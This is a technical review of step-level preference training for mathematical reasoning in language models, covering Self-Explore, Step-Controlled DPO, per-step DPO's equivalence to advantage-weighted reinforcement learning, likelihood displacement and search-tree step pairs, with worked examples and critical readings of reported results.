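Step-DPO relies on GPT-4 or a person to find the first wrong step in each solution. Two other methods from 2024 build step pairs by checking only the final answer. Self-Explore takes a wrong solution and looks for the step after which the model can no longer reach the right answer. Step-Controlled DPO takes a correct solution and makes the model go wrong after a chosen step.

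### How Self-Explore finds the first pit

In *SELF-EXPLORE*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a pretrained model on human solutions to a set of problems and use it to sample 100 new solutions per problem. They then train the original pretrained model on the samples that ended in the right answer, which is known as rejection sampling fine-tuning. The resulting model explores the wrong solutions and serves as the reference model for DPO.

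Self-Explore samples four continuations from the model after each step of a wrong solution, stopping at the first step from which all four fail to reach the right answer. This step is called the first pit. The rejected text is the pit alone, and the prefix is the steps before it. The chosen text is a complete continuation from that prefix to the right answer, which exists because at least one of the four continuations sampled after the previous step succeeded. If the very first step is the pit, the chosen text is a correct solution from the original samples.

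Suppose that, in the wrong solution to the congruence problem, three of the four continuations from step 1 reach the right answer, two from step 2, one from step 3 and none from step 4, which contains the false sum. Step 4 is then the first pit. The resulting pair is the one Step-DPO would build, except that the chosen text continues to the final answer.

Hwang and colleagues took the labelling idea from Math-Shepherd, which used such labels to train a separate reward model. Self-Explore leaves out the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) adopted the same scheme for most of its per-step DPO experiments.

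### Why a pit can be a correct step

The search measures the model's chances of success from a step, so it can mark a correct step as a pit. Suppose the model handles large negative numbers badly, and all four continuations from $2104 - 4609 = -2505$ end in a wrong answer. Step 3 is then the first pit, although the subtraction is correct. The chosen text might start from step 2 and reduce both numbers before subtracting, giving $x \equiv 4 - 1 = 3 \pmod{12}$. Training on this pair steers the model away from a correct step and towards a route it can finish. Hwang and colleagues often call the pit the first wrong step, but they accept that it may simply be a step the model cannot use. The search can also miss a wrong step, if a continuation from it corrects the mistake or reaches the right answer by chance.

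With only four samples, the result depends heavily on chance. If the model succeeds one time in ten from a correct step, all four continuations fail with probability $0.9^4$, or 66%. With 32 samples, the probability is 3%. Even so, taking more samples did not produce better training data when Hwang and colleagues tried it with Mistral-7B.

| Continuations per step | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Average position of the first pit on MATH |
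|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.0 | 17.5 | 1.86 |
| 8 | 69.9 | 17.4 | 2.19 |
| 16 | 70.8 | 17.4 | 2.61 |
| 32 | 70.1 | 17.1 | 3.13 |

The scores differ by no more than sampling error, but the position of the pit is more informative. With four samples, the pit typically fell within the first two or three steps, and with 32 it came more than a step later. Many of the steps that the model learned to avoid with four samples must therefore have sometimes led to the right answer. Hwang and colleagues argue that such steps are still worth avoiding, since a route that seldom works is a poor choice if a safer one exists. This is reasonable, but it means that Self-Explore teaches the model to favour the steps most likely to work for it, as well as to avoid mistakes.

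### Gains for three 7B models

Self-Explore improved GSM8K accuracy over supervised fine-tuning by 13.2 points for Mistral-7B, 10.2 for Llemma-7B and 11.3 for DeepSeekMath-7B. On MATH, the gains were 2.0, 3.2 and 3.5 points.

These figures overstate what the step pairs contribute, because the baseline model was trained on only about 7,500 human solutions per dataset. For DeepSeekMath on GSM8K, the reported scores imply an accuracy of 67.2% after supervised fine-tuning. Rejection sampling fine-tuning raised this to 71.4%, DPO on whole answers to 74.8% and Self-Explore to 78.5%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the model's own correct solutions and from whole-answer pairs.

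Hwang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on MATH to the difficulty of its problems. Even with 100 attempts, the models produced four or more distinct correct solutions for only 49% to 65% of the training problems. An explorer that rarely succeeds finds pits almost everywhere and produces few good continuations.

The training also made the models' solutions less varied. Hwang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each MATH test problem from the DeepSeekMath models. Self-Explore had the highest average accuracy, at 36.7%, against 33.7% for whole-answer DPO and 33.6% for rejection sampling fine-tuning. But with majority voting, the model with only rejection sampling fine-tuning overtook Self-Explore at six samples, and the supervised model overtook it at 15. Self-Explore is therefore most useful when the model gets a single attempt. Whole-answer DPO also reduced variety, so step pairs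 are not the only cause.

### What to choose and what to reject

Self-Explore compares a long chosen text with a short rejected one. To test whether this difference in length matters, Hwang and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath on four versions of the data.

| Chosen text | Rejected text | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| Continuation to the right answer | First pit only | 78.47 | 37.68 |
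| First step of that continuation | First pit only | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| Continuation to the right answer | First pit and everything after it | 75.89 | 36.82 |

The first two rows can be compared fairly directly. The search discarded fewer than 1% of the original pairs, so both versions have nearly the same number of pairs and start from the same wrong solutions. Self-Explore's version solved 48 more GSM8K problems and 138 more MATH problems. The step pairs also did better than the original pairs when Hwang and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with IPO or KTO, two other ways of learning from preferences.

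The format in the third row, which is the same as Step-DPO's, beat whole-answer pairs by only 0.9 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH. Step-DPO's advantage over DPO on MATH was also 0.8 points for Lai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. The match may be a coincidence, since the two teams used different models and found their rejected steps in different ways. Even so, most of Self-Explore's advantage over whole-answer DPO disappeared when the chosen text stopped after one step.

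A likely reason is that the DPO loss adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a text. When the chosen text is a full continuation and the rejected text is a single step, most of the terms in the gradient raise the probability of correct reasoning. The imitation term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO has a similar effect. Nobody has tested whether training on one-step pairs with that term would close the gap.

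In Hwang and colleagues' example, the model adds 0.04 where it should subtract, and then continues sensibly. The last row shows that penalising those later steps lowered scores by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH. The team had already removed the final-answer line from all rejected texts, because models trained with it began to give answers that contradicted their reasoning. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) goes further by weighting each token of a wrong solution, so that the penalty falls mainly on the tokens most likely to lead to a wrong answer.

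### Replacing the explorer with a judge

Hwang and colleagues also tested how much Self-Explore loses by not using a judge. They took 5,800 wrong GSM8K solutions, one per problem, and trained Mistral-7B on pairs built with different explorers. When GPT-4 was the explorer, it tended to point out the error instead of continuing from it, so the team asked it to name the first wrong step and write a correct continuation, which in effect made it a judge.

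| Source of the pairs | Mistral-7B on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None (rejection sampling fine-tuning only) | 63.7 |
| Whole answers | 66.6 |
| Mistral-7B as explorer | 68.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B as explorer | 66.8 |
| GPT-4 | 69.1 |

Mistral solved only nine more test problems when trained on GPT-4's pairs than when trained on its own, even though the team had restricted the data to problems that GPT-4 could solve. DeepSeekMath is better at GSM8K than Mistral, but it worked less well as Mistral's explorer than Mistral itself did. Hwang and colleagues suggest that DPO works better when the chosen texts are close to what the model itself would write, which agrees with Lai and colleagues' finding about self-generated corrections. Another reason may be that DeepSeekMath places some pits too late for Mistral, because it can recover from steps that Mistral can't.

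### Provoking errors with temperature

Self-Explore must search for the point where a solution fails. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this search by creating the failure. It starts from a solution with the right final answer, keeps the first few steps and has the model rewrite the rest at a higher temperature.

Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model gives a correct digit a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, the wrong digit's probability rises to 12% at a temperature of 1.1 and to 17% at 1.4. Over dozens of tokens, these small increases produce many more mistakes.

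Lu and colleagues found that a sudden jump to a high temperature could produce garbled strings, which contain no reasoning error to learn from. They therefore set the temperature to 1.1 for the first new step and raise it by 0.05 for each further step, up to 1.4. They resample until a solution ends in a wrong answer. The kept steps become the prefix, the rest of the original solution becomes the chosen text, and the rest of the wrong solution becomes the rejected text.

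In the correct solution to the congruence problem, the first step is that 4609 leaves remainder 1 and the second is that 2104 leaves remainder 4. If the fork comes after the first step, the model might write that 2104 leaves remainder 3 and conclude that $x = 2$. The rejected text contains both the error and the conclusion drawn from it.

The error can occur at any step after the fork. The first new step, generated at the lowest temperature, may well be correct, with the error coming two or three steps later. The rejected text can therefore begin with correct steps and end with valid deductions from a wrong one. In Self-Explore's ablation, this format did worse than rejecting only the pit. Step-Controlled DPO cannot easily switch to the better format because it has no judge or search to identify which new step is wrong.

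The method also assumes that a solution with the right answer has correct steps. Lu and colleagues discarded solutions that contained words such as "error" or "apologies", then checked 87 of the rest by hand and found two wrong steps out of 369. That is reassuring after Uesato and colleagues' findings, although with a sample of 87 solutions the true error rate could still be several per cent. However, *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) finds unreliable tokens inside solutions with correct answers in reinforcement learning with GRPO.

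### Results with and without code

Lu and colleagues mixed their step-controlled pairs with ordinary whole-answer pairs to teach the general form of a solution. They tested three versions of Mistral-7B. Two write solutions that alternate between text and program code, and the third, MetaMath, writes plain text. Because the step-controlled pairs might help only by adding data, the team also trained a DPO baseline on an equal number of whole-answer pairs, about 30,000 in total.

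| Starting model | Test | Before (%) | DPO (%) | DPO, equal data (%) | Step-Controlled DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' own (code) | GSM8K | 76.8 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| | MATH | 43.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MathCoder (code) | GSM8K | 78.1 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 80.4 |
| | MATH | 39.3 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| MetaMath (plain) | GSM8K | 77.7 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| | MATH | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |

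When models wrote solutions with code, Step-Controlled DPO beat the equal-data baseline by one to two points on GSM8K and by about two on MATH. For MathCoder, however, DPO did worse with the larger dataset than with the smaller one, and Step-Controlled DPO's advantage on MATH over the smaller-dataset version is only 0.4 points, or 20 problems. For MetaMath, which wrote solutions without code, the gains of 0.3 points on each test are too small to count as evidence. MetaMath also differed from the other models in its fine-tuning data and its value of $\beta$, so the solution format may not explain its weaker result.

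Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on InternLM2-20B with five English and Chinese tests. Step-Controlled DPO beat the equal-data baseline on all five, by 0.3 to 1.0 points on four and by 4.4 on MGSM-zh, a set of 250 Chinese word problems. They reported no error bars because repeated training runs would have cost too much. The best argument for the method is its consistency, since it had the highest score in all 11 comparisons across four models. However, those comparisons are not independent, because each model supplied at least two.

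### Pictures of token-level credit

Lu and colleagues also tried to show that their models had learned where errors lie. They coloured each token $x_t$ of a solution according to

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})},$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the problem and all the earlier tokens. This is the token's share of the reward in the DPO loss, so a model that has learned to avoid an error should give its tokens a low value. In one example, the solution turns "4 less than a dozen" into $4 \times (12 - 4)$. The Step-Controlled DPO model's colouring highlights this expression, and the DPO model's colouring does not.

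The paper gives five such examples, all hand-picked, and doesn't report how often the highlighting falls on the real error. According to the captions, darker means higher reward, yet the highlighted tokens are the mistakes. If that is correct, training made these mistakes more likely relative to the other tokens. The captions probably have the scale reversed, but we can't confirm this from the pictures alone.

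The technique comes from *From r to Q* (2024), which derived the token-level reward and has the same puzzling caption. In its main example, a model trained with plain DPO on whole summaries highlighted a wrong salary and a wrong position planted in a summary of a post about a job offer. Whole-answer training can therefore locate errors at least sometimes, so a handful of failures is weak evidence against it. *From r to Q* described its observation as qualitative and called for a larger study.

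Quantitative results would be more convincing than pictures. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes similar pictures, but also tests its variant of DPO on new preference pairs. The variant ranked the better response higher 73.6% of the time. However, this test compares whole responses rather than individual steps. For mathematics, one could have people mark the first wrong step in a few hundred solutions and count how often that step has the lowest reward.

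### Whether provoked errors resemble natural ones

Self-Explore trains the model on mistakes it made at an ordinary temperature of 0.7. Step-Controlled DPO also uses the model's own mistakes, but generates them under conditions outside normal use. If the model would almost never make these mistakes otherwise, lowering their probability will change little.

In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) give some grounds for this concern. They had GPT-4o classify errors on MATH and found that, when models always picked the most likely token, the common errors were misread questions, misapplied formulas and miscalculations, and nonsensical output was generally absent. As they raised the temperature for LLaMA3-8B, nonsense began to appear and became more frequent. They name Step-Controlled DPO among the methods that sample errors by raising the temperature. Lu and colleagues meant their gradual schedule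 to limit this problem and report that it reduced garbled text, but they did not classify the remaining errors.

The mix of natural errors evidently depends on the model, the problems and the definitions. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 75% of Qwen2-7B's errors are slips within a step, such as a miscalculation or a dropped term. That would favour raising the temperature, which easily produces such slips. But *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that only 7 of 74 wrong solutions by GPT-4 contained a calculation error that carried through to later steps, the type the researchers had been planting artificially.

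Artificial errors can still make useful preference pairs. Xu and colleagues had Qwen2-7B-Instruct insert mistakes into its own correct steps by changing around ten tokens. They trained on these step pairs together with whole-solution pairs, and added an imitation term whenever the chosen text became less likely than at the start of training. MATH accuracy rose from 52.2% to 59.9%. They report a four-point lead over Step-DPO, but they compare their result with Step-DPO's score for a different version of Qwen2-7B. Lai and colleagues had reported 58.6% for the Instruct version, which makes the lead 1.3 points.

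Pan and colleagues even found an advantage in planted errors. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on solutions that contain a mistake and then correct it. The model scored 38.3% on MATH when trained on a mixture of its own mistakes and mistakes that GPT-4o had written to match common types, compared with 32.1% when trained on the same number of examples with only its own mistakes. They attribute the gain to the greater variety of errors, but GPT-4o also wrote the correct steps before each planted mistake, and the model may have learned from those.

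The strongest evidence on the other side is in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025), which trained three small models to flag and correct errors inserted into worked multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. For multiplication, the error generator was realistic enough to reproduce at least 95% of each model's own errors exactly within 10,000 tries. The models still coped badly with errors that arose naturally. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B corrected 99% of the planted errors in multiplication but only 40% of the natural ones. In Sudoku, it recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's mistakes depend on their context, so training on the same wrong strings is not enough.

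Their models learned by imitation and had to notice and repair errors already written. Step-Controlled DPO only has to make errors less likely, which may transfer more easily. But raising the temperature can cause errors at steps the model normally gets right, and training on pairs built from them may do little to reduce the errors the model makes without the raised temperature.

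## Per-step DPO and its equivalence to reinforcement learning

Self-Explore judges a step by whether the model can still reach the right answer after it. In June 2024, Setlur, Garg and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, gave this idea a theoretical basis in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They proved that DPO on suitably sampled step pairs has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning. They also reported that step training made their practice problems eight times as useful. But the pairs in their mathematics experiments differ from those in the theorem, so it is unclear how much of this improvement the theorem explains.

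### Step value and advantage

The value of a step is the probability that a solution continued from it ends in the right answer. If $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:i-1}$ the steps so far and $s_i$ the next step, then

$$Q(x, s_{1:i-1}; s_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_{1:i}, s_{i+1}, \dots, s_L)\big].$$

Here a model writes the remaining steps $s_{i+1}, \dots, s_L$, and the reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The advantage of a step is the change in value that it brings:

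$$A(x, s_{1:i-1}; s_i) = Q(x, s_{1:i-1}; s_i) - Q(x, s_{1:i-2}; s_{i-1}).$$

Suppose that, in the wrong solution to the congruence problem, the model succeeds in 40% of attempts when continuing from step 3, in 2% from the false sum in step 4, and never from step 5. Steps 4 and 5 have almost the same value, but their advantages are −0.38 and −0.02, so step 4 gets nearly all the blame.

### The theorem and its proof

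Theorem 6.1 starts from prefixes written by the fine-tuned model, $\pi_{\text{sft}}$. For each prefix, the same model writes two candidate steps, $s$ and $s'$, and a random draw marks $s$ as chosen with probability $\sigma(A(s) - A(s'))$. The theorem states that the model with the lowest DPO loss on such pairs, with $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ as the reference model, also maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{sft}}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi(s_i \mid x, s_{1:i-1}) \cdot \exp\left(\frac{A(x, s_{1:i-1}; s_i)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

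This is the objective of advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. The model imitates its own solutions, but steps with a high advantage count for more.

The proof compares the two solutions at a fixed prefix. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the advantage as the hidden reward. Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the reward, rearranged, then gives the DPO solution:

$$\pi^*(s \mid x, s_{1:i-1}) \propto \pi_{\text{sft}}(s \mid x, s_{1:i-1}) \cdot \exp\left(\frac{A(x, s_{1:i-1}; s)}{\beta}\right).$$

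At the same prefix, the reinforcement learning objective is a sum of the log-probabilities $\log \pi(s)$, each weighted by $\pi_{\text{sft}}(s)\exp(A(s)/\beta)$. This sum is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, which gives the same formula.

For example, suppose the model is equally likely to write any of three next steps, which lead to the right answer 80%, 50% and 10% of the time. The value of the prefix is their average, 47%. Subtracting it from every step value doesn't change the relative sizes of the weights, so we can compute them directly from $Q$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are as follows.

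| Success after the step | Advantage | Weight $e^{Q/\beta}$ | Probability before | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.33 | 4.95 | 33% | 56% |
| 50% | +0.03 | 2.72 | 33% | 31% |
| 10% | −0.37 | 1.22 | 33% | 14% |

Expected success rises from 47% to 61%. A smaller $\beta$ puts more probability on the best step. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Setlur and colleagues used for MATH, that step would get 95% of the probability, and expected success would reach 79%.

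This result depends on the random labels. In the example, the draw marks the 80% step as better than the 10% step only 67% of the time, and these odds determine how large a difference DPO learns. Practical methods instead always choose the step that looks better. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two steps grows, so it has no finite optimum, and the outcome depends on when training stops.

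### What "eightfold" measures

For the scaling study, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on increasingly large sets of these problems. The error rate fell slowly, roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic problems. On these curves, doubling the data removes about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

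The next experiment used rejection sampling fine-tuning, with up to four different correct self-generated solutions per problem. The resulting model did as well as one trained on twice as many problems with solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini. Even with only one solution per problem, training on self-generated solutions was better than training on those from the stronger models, by more than 1%. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the model's own text being easier to fit, which is similar to how Lai and colleagues explained the success of self-generated corrections.

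The team kept the set of problems fixed at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000. The gains levelled off, and performance on GSM8K could get worse.

Per-step DPO, the team's name for DPO on pairs that penalise a wrong solution only up to its first pit, did as well as ordinary fine-tuning on about eight times as many synthetic problems. This eightfold gain is in the number of problems, not in errors or computing time. If the fitted curves hold, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, where an error rate of 60% would fall to 54%. The eightfold gain includes a twofold gain from self-generated solutions, so the wrong solutions contributed about a factor of four. The method needs fewer problems but many more rollouts.

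Ordinary DPO, which paired right and wrong solutions without regard to their steps, did not improve on the fine-tuned model, and its results worsened as the number of problems grew. Tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent this. Pairing solutions that differed as much as possible in wording helped somewhat, but still did worse than per-step DPO. However, whole-answer DPO had improved DeepSeekMath in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, and Setlur and colleagues used the plain DPO loss, without the imitation term that had greatly improved Pang and colleagues' results.

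### Planted spurious steps

Setlur and colleagues blame the plateau on spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant but appear in solutions that still reach the right answer. In one example, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice as much, so she needs $5 more. A model's solution includes the false statement that Betty needs $200 in total, but this figure isn't used later and the final answer, 5, is correct. Checking only the final answer lets the false statement into the training data.

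To test this explanation, the team found steps from which the model usually went wrong and inserted them at random into correct solutions, leaving the right final answers in place. A model trained on this data did worse than the model that had generated the solutions, and often produced more wrong steps of the same kind. Per-step DPO on the newly trained model's own wrong solutions then raised its accuracy by more than 6%.

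This is good evidence that stepwise training can remove a recurring error, at least one that often leads to wrong answers. An error that rarely changes the final answer is harder to remove. If the model usually writes the false statement about $200 but still answers correctly, rollouts give that step a high value and training can reinforce it.

A related limit appeared in an experiment with a small puzzle. GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, received a scrambled list of links that formed two paths from a common starting point, such as 8–3–10–1 and 8–17–14–13. It had to write the path from 8 to 13. Choosing 17 over 3 is hard because it requires working backwards from 13, while the remaining numbers can be copied from the list. Ordinary fine-tuning memorised the right choice for each training example instead of learning to work backwards. Per-step DPO sharply reduced the test error when it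 started after 60 or 200 fine-tuning updates, but made no difference after 580. By then the model had memorised the choices so well that its rollouts nearly always succeeded, leaving no low-value steps to correct.

### Where the experiments depart from the theorem

The puzzle experiment nearly met the theorem's conditions. Its pairs shared a prefix, and the chosen and rejected steps were those with the highest and lowest estimated advantage. The mathematics experiments used a cruder method. The team took eight wrong solutions per problem and searched each for its first pit, the first step from which no sampled continuation reached the right answer. Self-Explore does the same, but with four continuations per step instead of five.

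In the algorithm as printed, the rejected text is the wrong solution from its beginning up to the pit, and the chosen text is a complete correct solution to the same problem. The two need not share a prefix, so nothing has to cancel. In the congruence problem, training could again push down the correct steps 1 to 3 along with the false sum, and spare only step 5. (The paper's appendix says that the data follow Hwang and colleagues' procedure, which does use a shared prefix, so the code may differ from the printed algorithm.)

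The theorem does not cover such pairs, which Setlur and colleagues present as an approximation. They found that per-step DPO raised the average step value at every position in a solution, as advantage-weighted learning should, but other methods that improve the model could have the same effect. The team got a closer approximation by also searching correct solutions for low-value steps and rejecting those, which lowered the error rate on MATH further at every dataset size.

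The value estimates are also weak, because the measure is lenient: it counts a success if any of five attempts succeeds. A step from which a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time gets a value of 41%, while steps with success rates of 50% and 80% get 97% and almost 100%. The estimates therefore separate poor steps from decent ones, but hardly separate decent steps from good ones. Setlur and colleagues chose this measure partly to reduce noise. It does so for decent steps, but for the 10% step it raises the variance of a yes-or-no result from 0.09 to 0.24. They also warn that overestimated advantages reduce the benefit of training, and that one lucky continuation can make a bad step look good.

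Estimates from a single attempt can be far worse. *AdaStep* (2026) gives an example from training an agent on household tasks with GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each action partly by how its own attempt turned out. In one successful attempt, cleaning an object received an advantage of 4.13, and in three others it received −0.74. The task required cooling the object, so cleaning it did not cause the success.

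### Why the chosen step can lose probability

Pairs that do fit the theorem carry a different risk. Two steps that the same model writes after the same prefix are often much alike, which can lead to likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen text's probability that Pang and colleagues saw with plain DPO. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the effect of one small update on a single pair. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts, meaning the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make each text more likely. The chosen text's probability then changes in proportion to

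$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The first term directly raises the chosen text's log-probability. The second is a side effect of lowering the rejected text's log-probability, and it is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. The chosen text's log-probability changes by $1 - 1.35 = -0.35$ units, and the rejected text's by $1.35 - 2.25 = -0.90$. Both texts become less likely, but the gap between their log-probabilities widens by 0.55, so the loss falls.

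Razin, Malladi and colleagues produced this effect with single words in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to answer a prompt with "No" rather than "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In a more realistic test, they used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests. Both responses were refusals in over 70% of the preference pairs, and the model's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

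An earlier explanation, from the Smaug researchers Pal and colleagues, was that displacement comes from texts that differ by only a few edits. When Razin and colleagues tested this on a general dataset of preferences, edit distance did not predict which pairs caused it. A measure based on the model's internal representations did. For each text, they added up the vectors that the model computes before predicting each token, giving totals $h_w$ and $h_l$, and calculated

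$$\text{CHES} = h_w \cdot h_l - \|h_w\|^2.$$

Chosen texts lost more probability as this score rose, but became more likely when the score was low. Step pairs that look almost identical are therefore not necessarily harmful, although similar wording after the same prefix probably produces similar vectors.

The length of the texts matters too. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected text was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs and the shorter one in low-scoring pairs. *ChainPrune* (2026) likewise describes a decline in reasoning when DPO favours the shorter chain of thought. Length may help explain why Self-Explore's pairs, which set a full continuation against a single step, worked better than one-step pairs. It may also have helped Setlur and colleagues, whose method shortened only the rejected text. But Razin and colleagues did not test mathematical steps, so this remains a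 conjecture.

A fall in the chosen step's probability is not always a problem. In the three-step example, the 50% step would usually be chosen over the 10% step, yet its probability falls from 33% to 31% at the optimum because the 80% step gains more. But few of the possible responses to a mathematics problem are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, so probability taken from a correct response can easily move to an incorrect one.

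The simplest remedy is Pang and colleagues' imitation term, which stopped the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate further, but with step pairs, this filtering could remove those that differ only by a small slip, which show most precisely what went wrong. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead proposes changing the DPO loss itself.

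### Restarting from critical steps

Guided Pivotal Optimization (*GPO*; Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds its pairs around the step with the highest advantage. *GPO* restates Theorem 6.1 for advantages measured with the reference model and proves it in the same way. In practice, the method runs four continuations from each step of a solution and picks the step that raises the success rate most, called the critical step. The model then continues from that step until it has produced one correct and one wrong solution, which form the pair.

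Their example is to find the date 24 hours from now, given that a week ago it was 1 September 2021. Of the six steps, only the second has continuations that reach the right answer, so it is the critical step. Both solutions in the pair contain this step, so it cancels out of the DPO loss. The pair therefore trains the model on what to do after a promising step, while Self-Explore trains it to avoid a step that does not lead to the right answer. The continuations also run to the final answer, so the theorem about single steps does not apply directly either.

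Yu and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with five training algorithms and seven benchmarks, and it improved the score in all 35 comparisons. With DPO, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.8% on 500 MATH problems and from 86.1% to 88.5% on GSM8K. The choice of step seems to matter, since with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, restarting from critical steps reached 87.9% on MATH, compared with 79.9% from random steps. More continuations per step also helped, up to about 12, whereas Hwang and colleagues had found no benefit beyond four.

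The size of these gains is uncertain for two reasons. Before this training, the model scored only 71.6% on the MATH problems, although DeepSeek had reported 92.8% for it on the same set. The test settings may have lowered its score, and some of the gain may have come from the model learning to cope with them. The paper also describes its results as averages of three runs, but every MATH and AIME score in the main table corresponds to a whole number of solved problems. This would be unlikely if the scores were averages, which suggests that each comes from a single run.

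### Which differences within a pair matter

All these methods assume that the model learns from the difference between success and failure. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested this with whole-answer pairs on Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that already scored about 71.1% on their mathematics tests. A smaller model wrote solutions to 3,500 problems, and the team paired these solutions in four ways. Pairs with a right answer chosen over a wrong one raised the score most, to 73.0%. Pairs in which both answers were wrong raised it least, to 71.9%. Even reversed pairs, with a wrong answer chosen over a right one, improved the model.

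Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. Yet training on the reversed pairs should, if anything, favour worse reasoning, so its success suggests that some of the gain comes from DPO training itself, regardless of the labels. A model that is already strong may improve with only a small change, for example in the style or length of its answers. If so, a gain of a point or two after step training is weak evidence that the model has learned which steps are correct.

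To find which differences do matter, the team took 16,500 pairs of solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter one. They had a language model rate each solution on five qualities, including accurate calculation, a sensible overall plan and step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before). For each quality, they trained on the pairs with the largest difference in ratings. Selecting for step coherence was the most consistently effective. On hard mathematics problems, training on 5,000 selected pairs gave results within 0.65 points of training on the full set, which reached 60%.

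The most useful whole-answer pairs were those whose reasoning differed most from step to step, which supports the idea behind step pairs. The support is limited because selecting for any of the five qualities gave similar results on the hard problems. The main comparison also lacks a random set of 5,000 pairs, which would show whether the selection mattered at all.

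## Step pairs taken from search trees

Step-DPO and Self-Explore each find one fork in a wrong solution, whereas a search tree contains many. The search tries several next steps from the same point, then several continuations of each, and so on. Steps that branch from the same point, called siblings, share a prefix, so any two of them can form a step pair.

Here is a small invented tree for the congruence problem $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$, whose answer is 3. The figures show how many of the attempts through each step reached the right answer.

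- **A.** Reduce both numbers first, giving $x + 1 \equiv 4$: 7 of 8
- **B.** Rearrange to $x \equiv 2104 - 4609$: 4 of 8
  - **C.** The difference is $-2505$: 4 of 6
    - **E.** Dividing by 12 leaves $-9$, and adding 12 gives 3: 4 of 4
    - **F.** Adding $12 \cdot 210$ gives 30: 0 of 2
  - **D.** The difference is $-2515$: 0 of 2

The tree yields three pairs. A is preferred to B when the prefix is the bare problem, C to D after B, and E to F after B and C. E and D cannot form a pair because their prefixes differ. Step-DPO would get only the last pair from a wrong solution that ran through F. In the first pair, B is rejected even though it is a valid step, because it leads to the right answer less often than A.

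Chia, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Paths Optimization*, build one of the simplest trees of this kind. They sample one correct solution and, from each point along it, up to ten continuations, until they have one that ends in the right answer and one that does not. Their loss adds an imitation term for the correct solution. They compared the method with ORPO, which trains on whole answers and also includes an imitation term, so the comparison avoids the weakness of Lai and colleagues' plain DPO baseline. LLaMA-3-8B trained on the branches scored 64.2% on GSM8K and 22.2% on MATH, against 61.7% and 21.3% with ORPO. The branches also gave the model more text to learn from, which may account for some of the difference.

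### Chain of Preference Optimization

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) takes its pairs from a tree-of-thought search, in which a language model proposes several next steps, rates them itself and continues only from the best. The search samples ten steps from each point and keeps five. To rate a step, the model writes a short justification and then a verdict of "likely" (10 points) or "impossible" (1 point), and the search averages several ratings.

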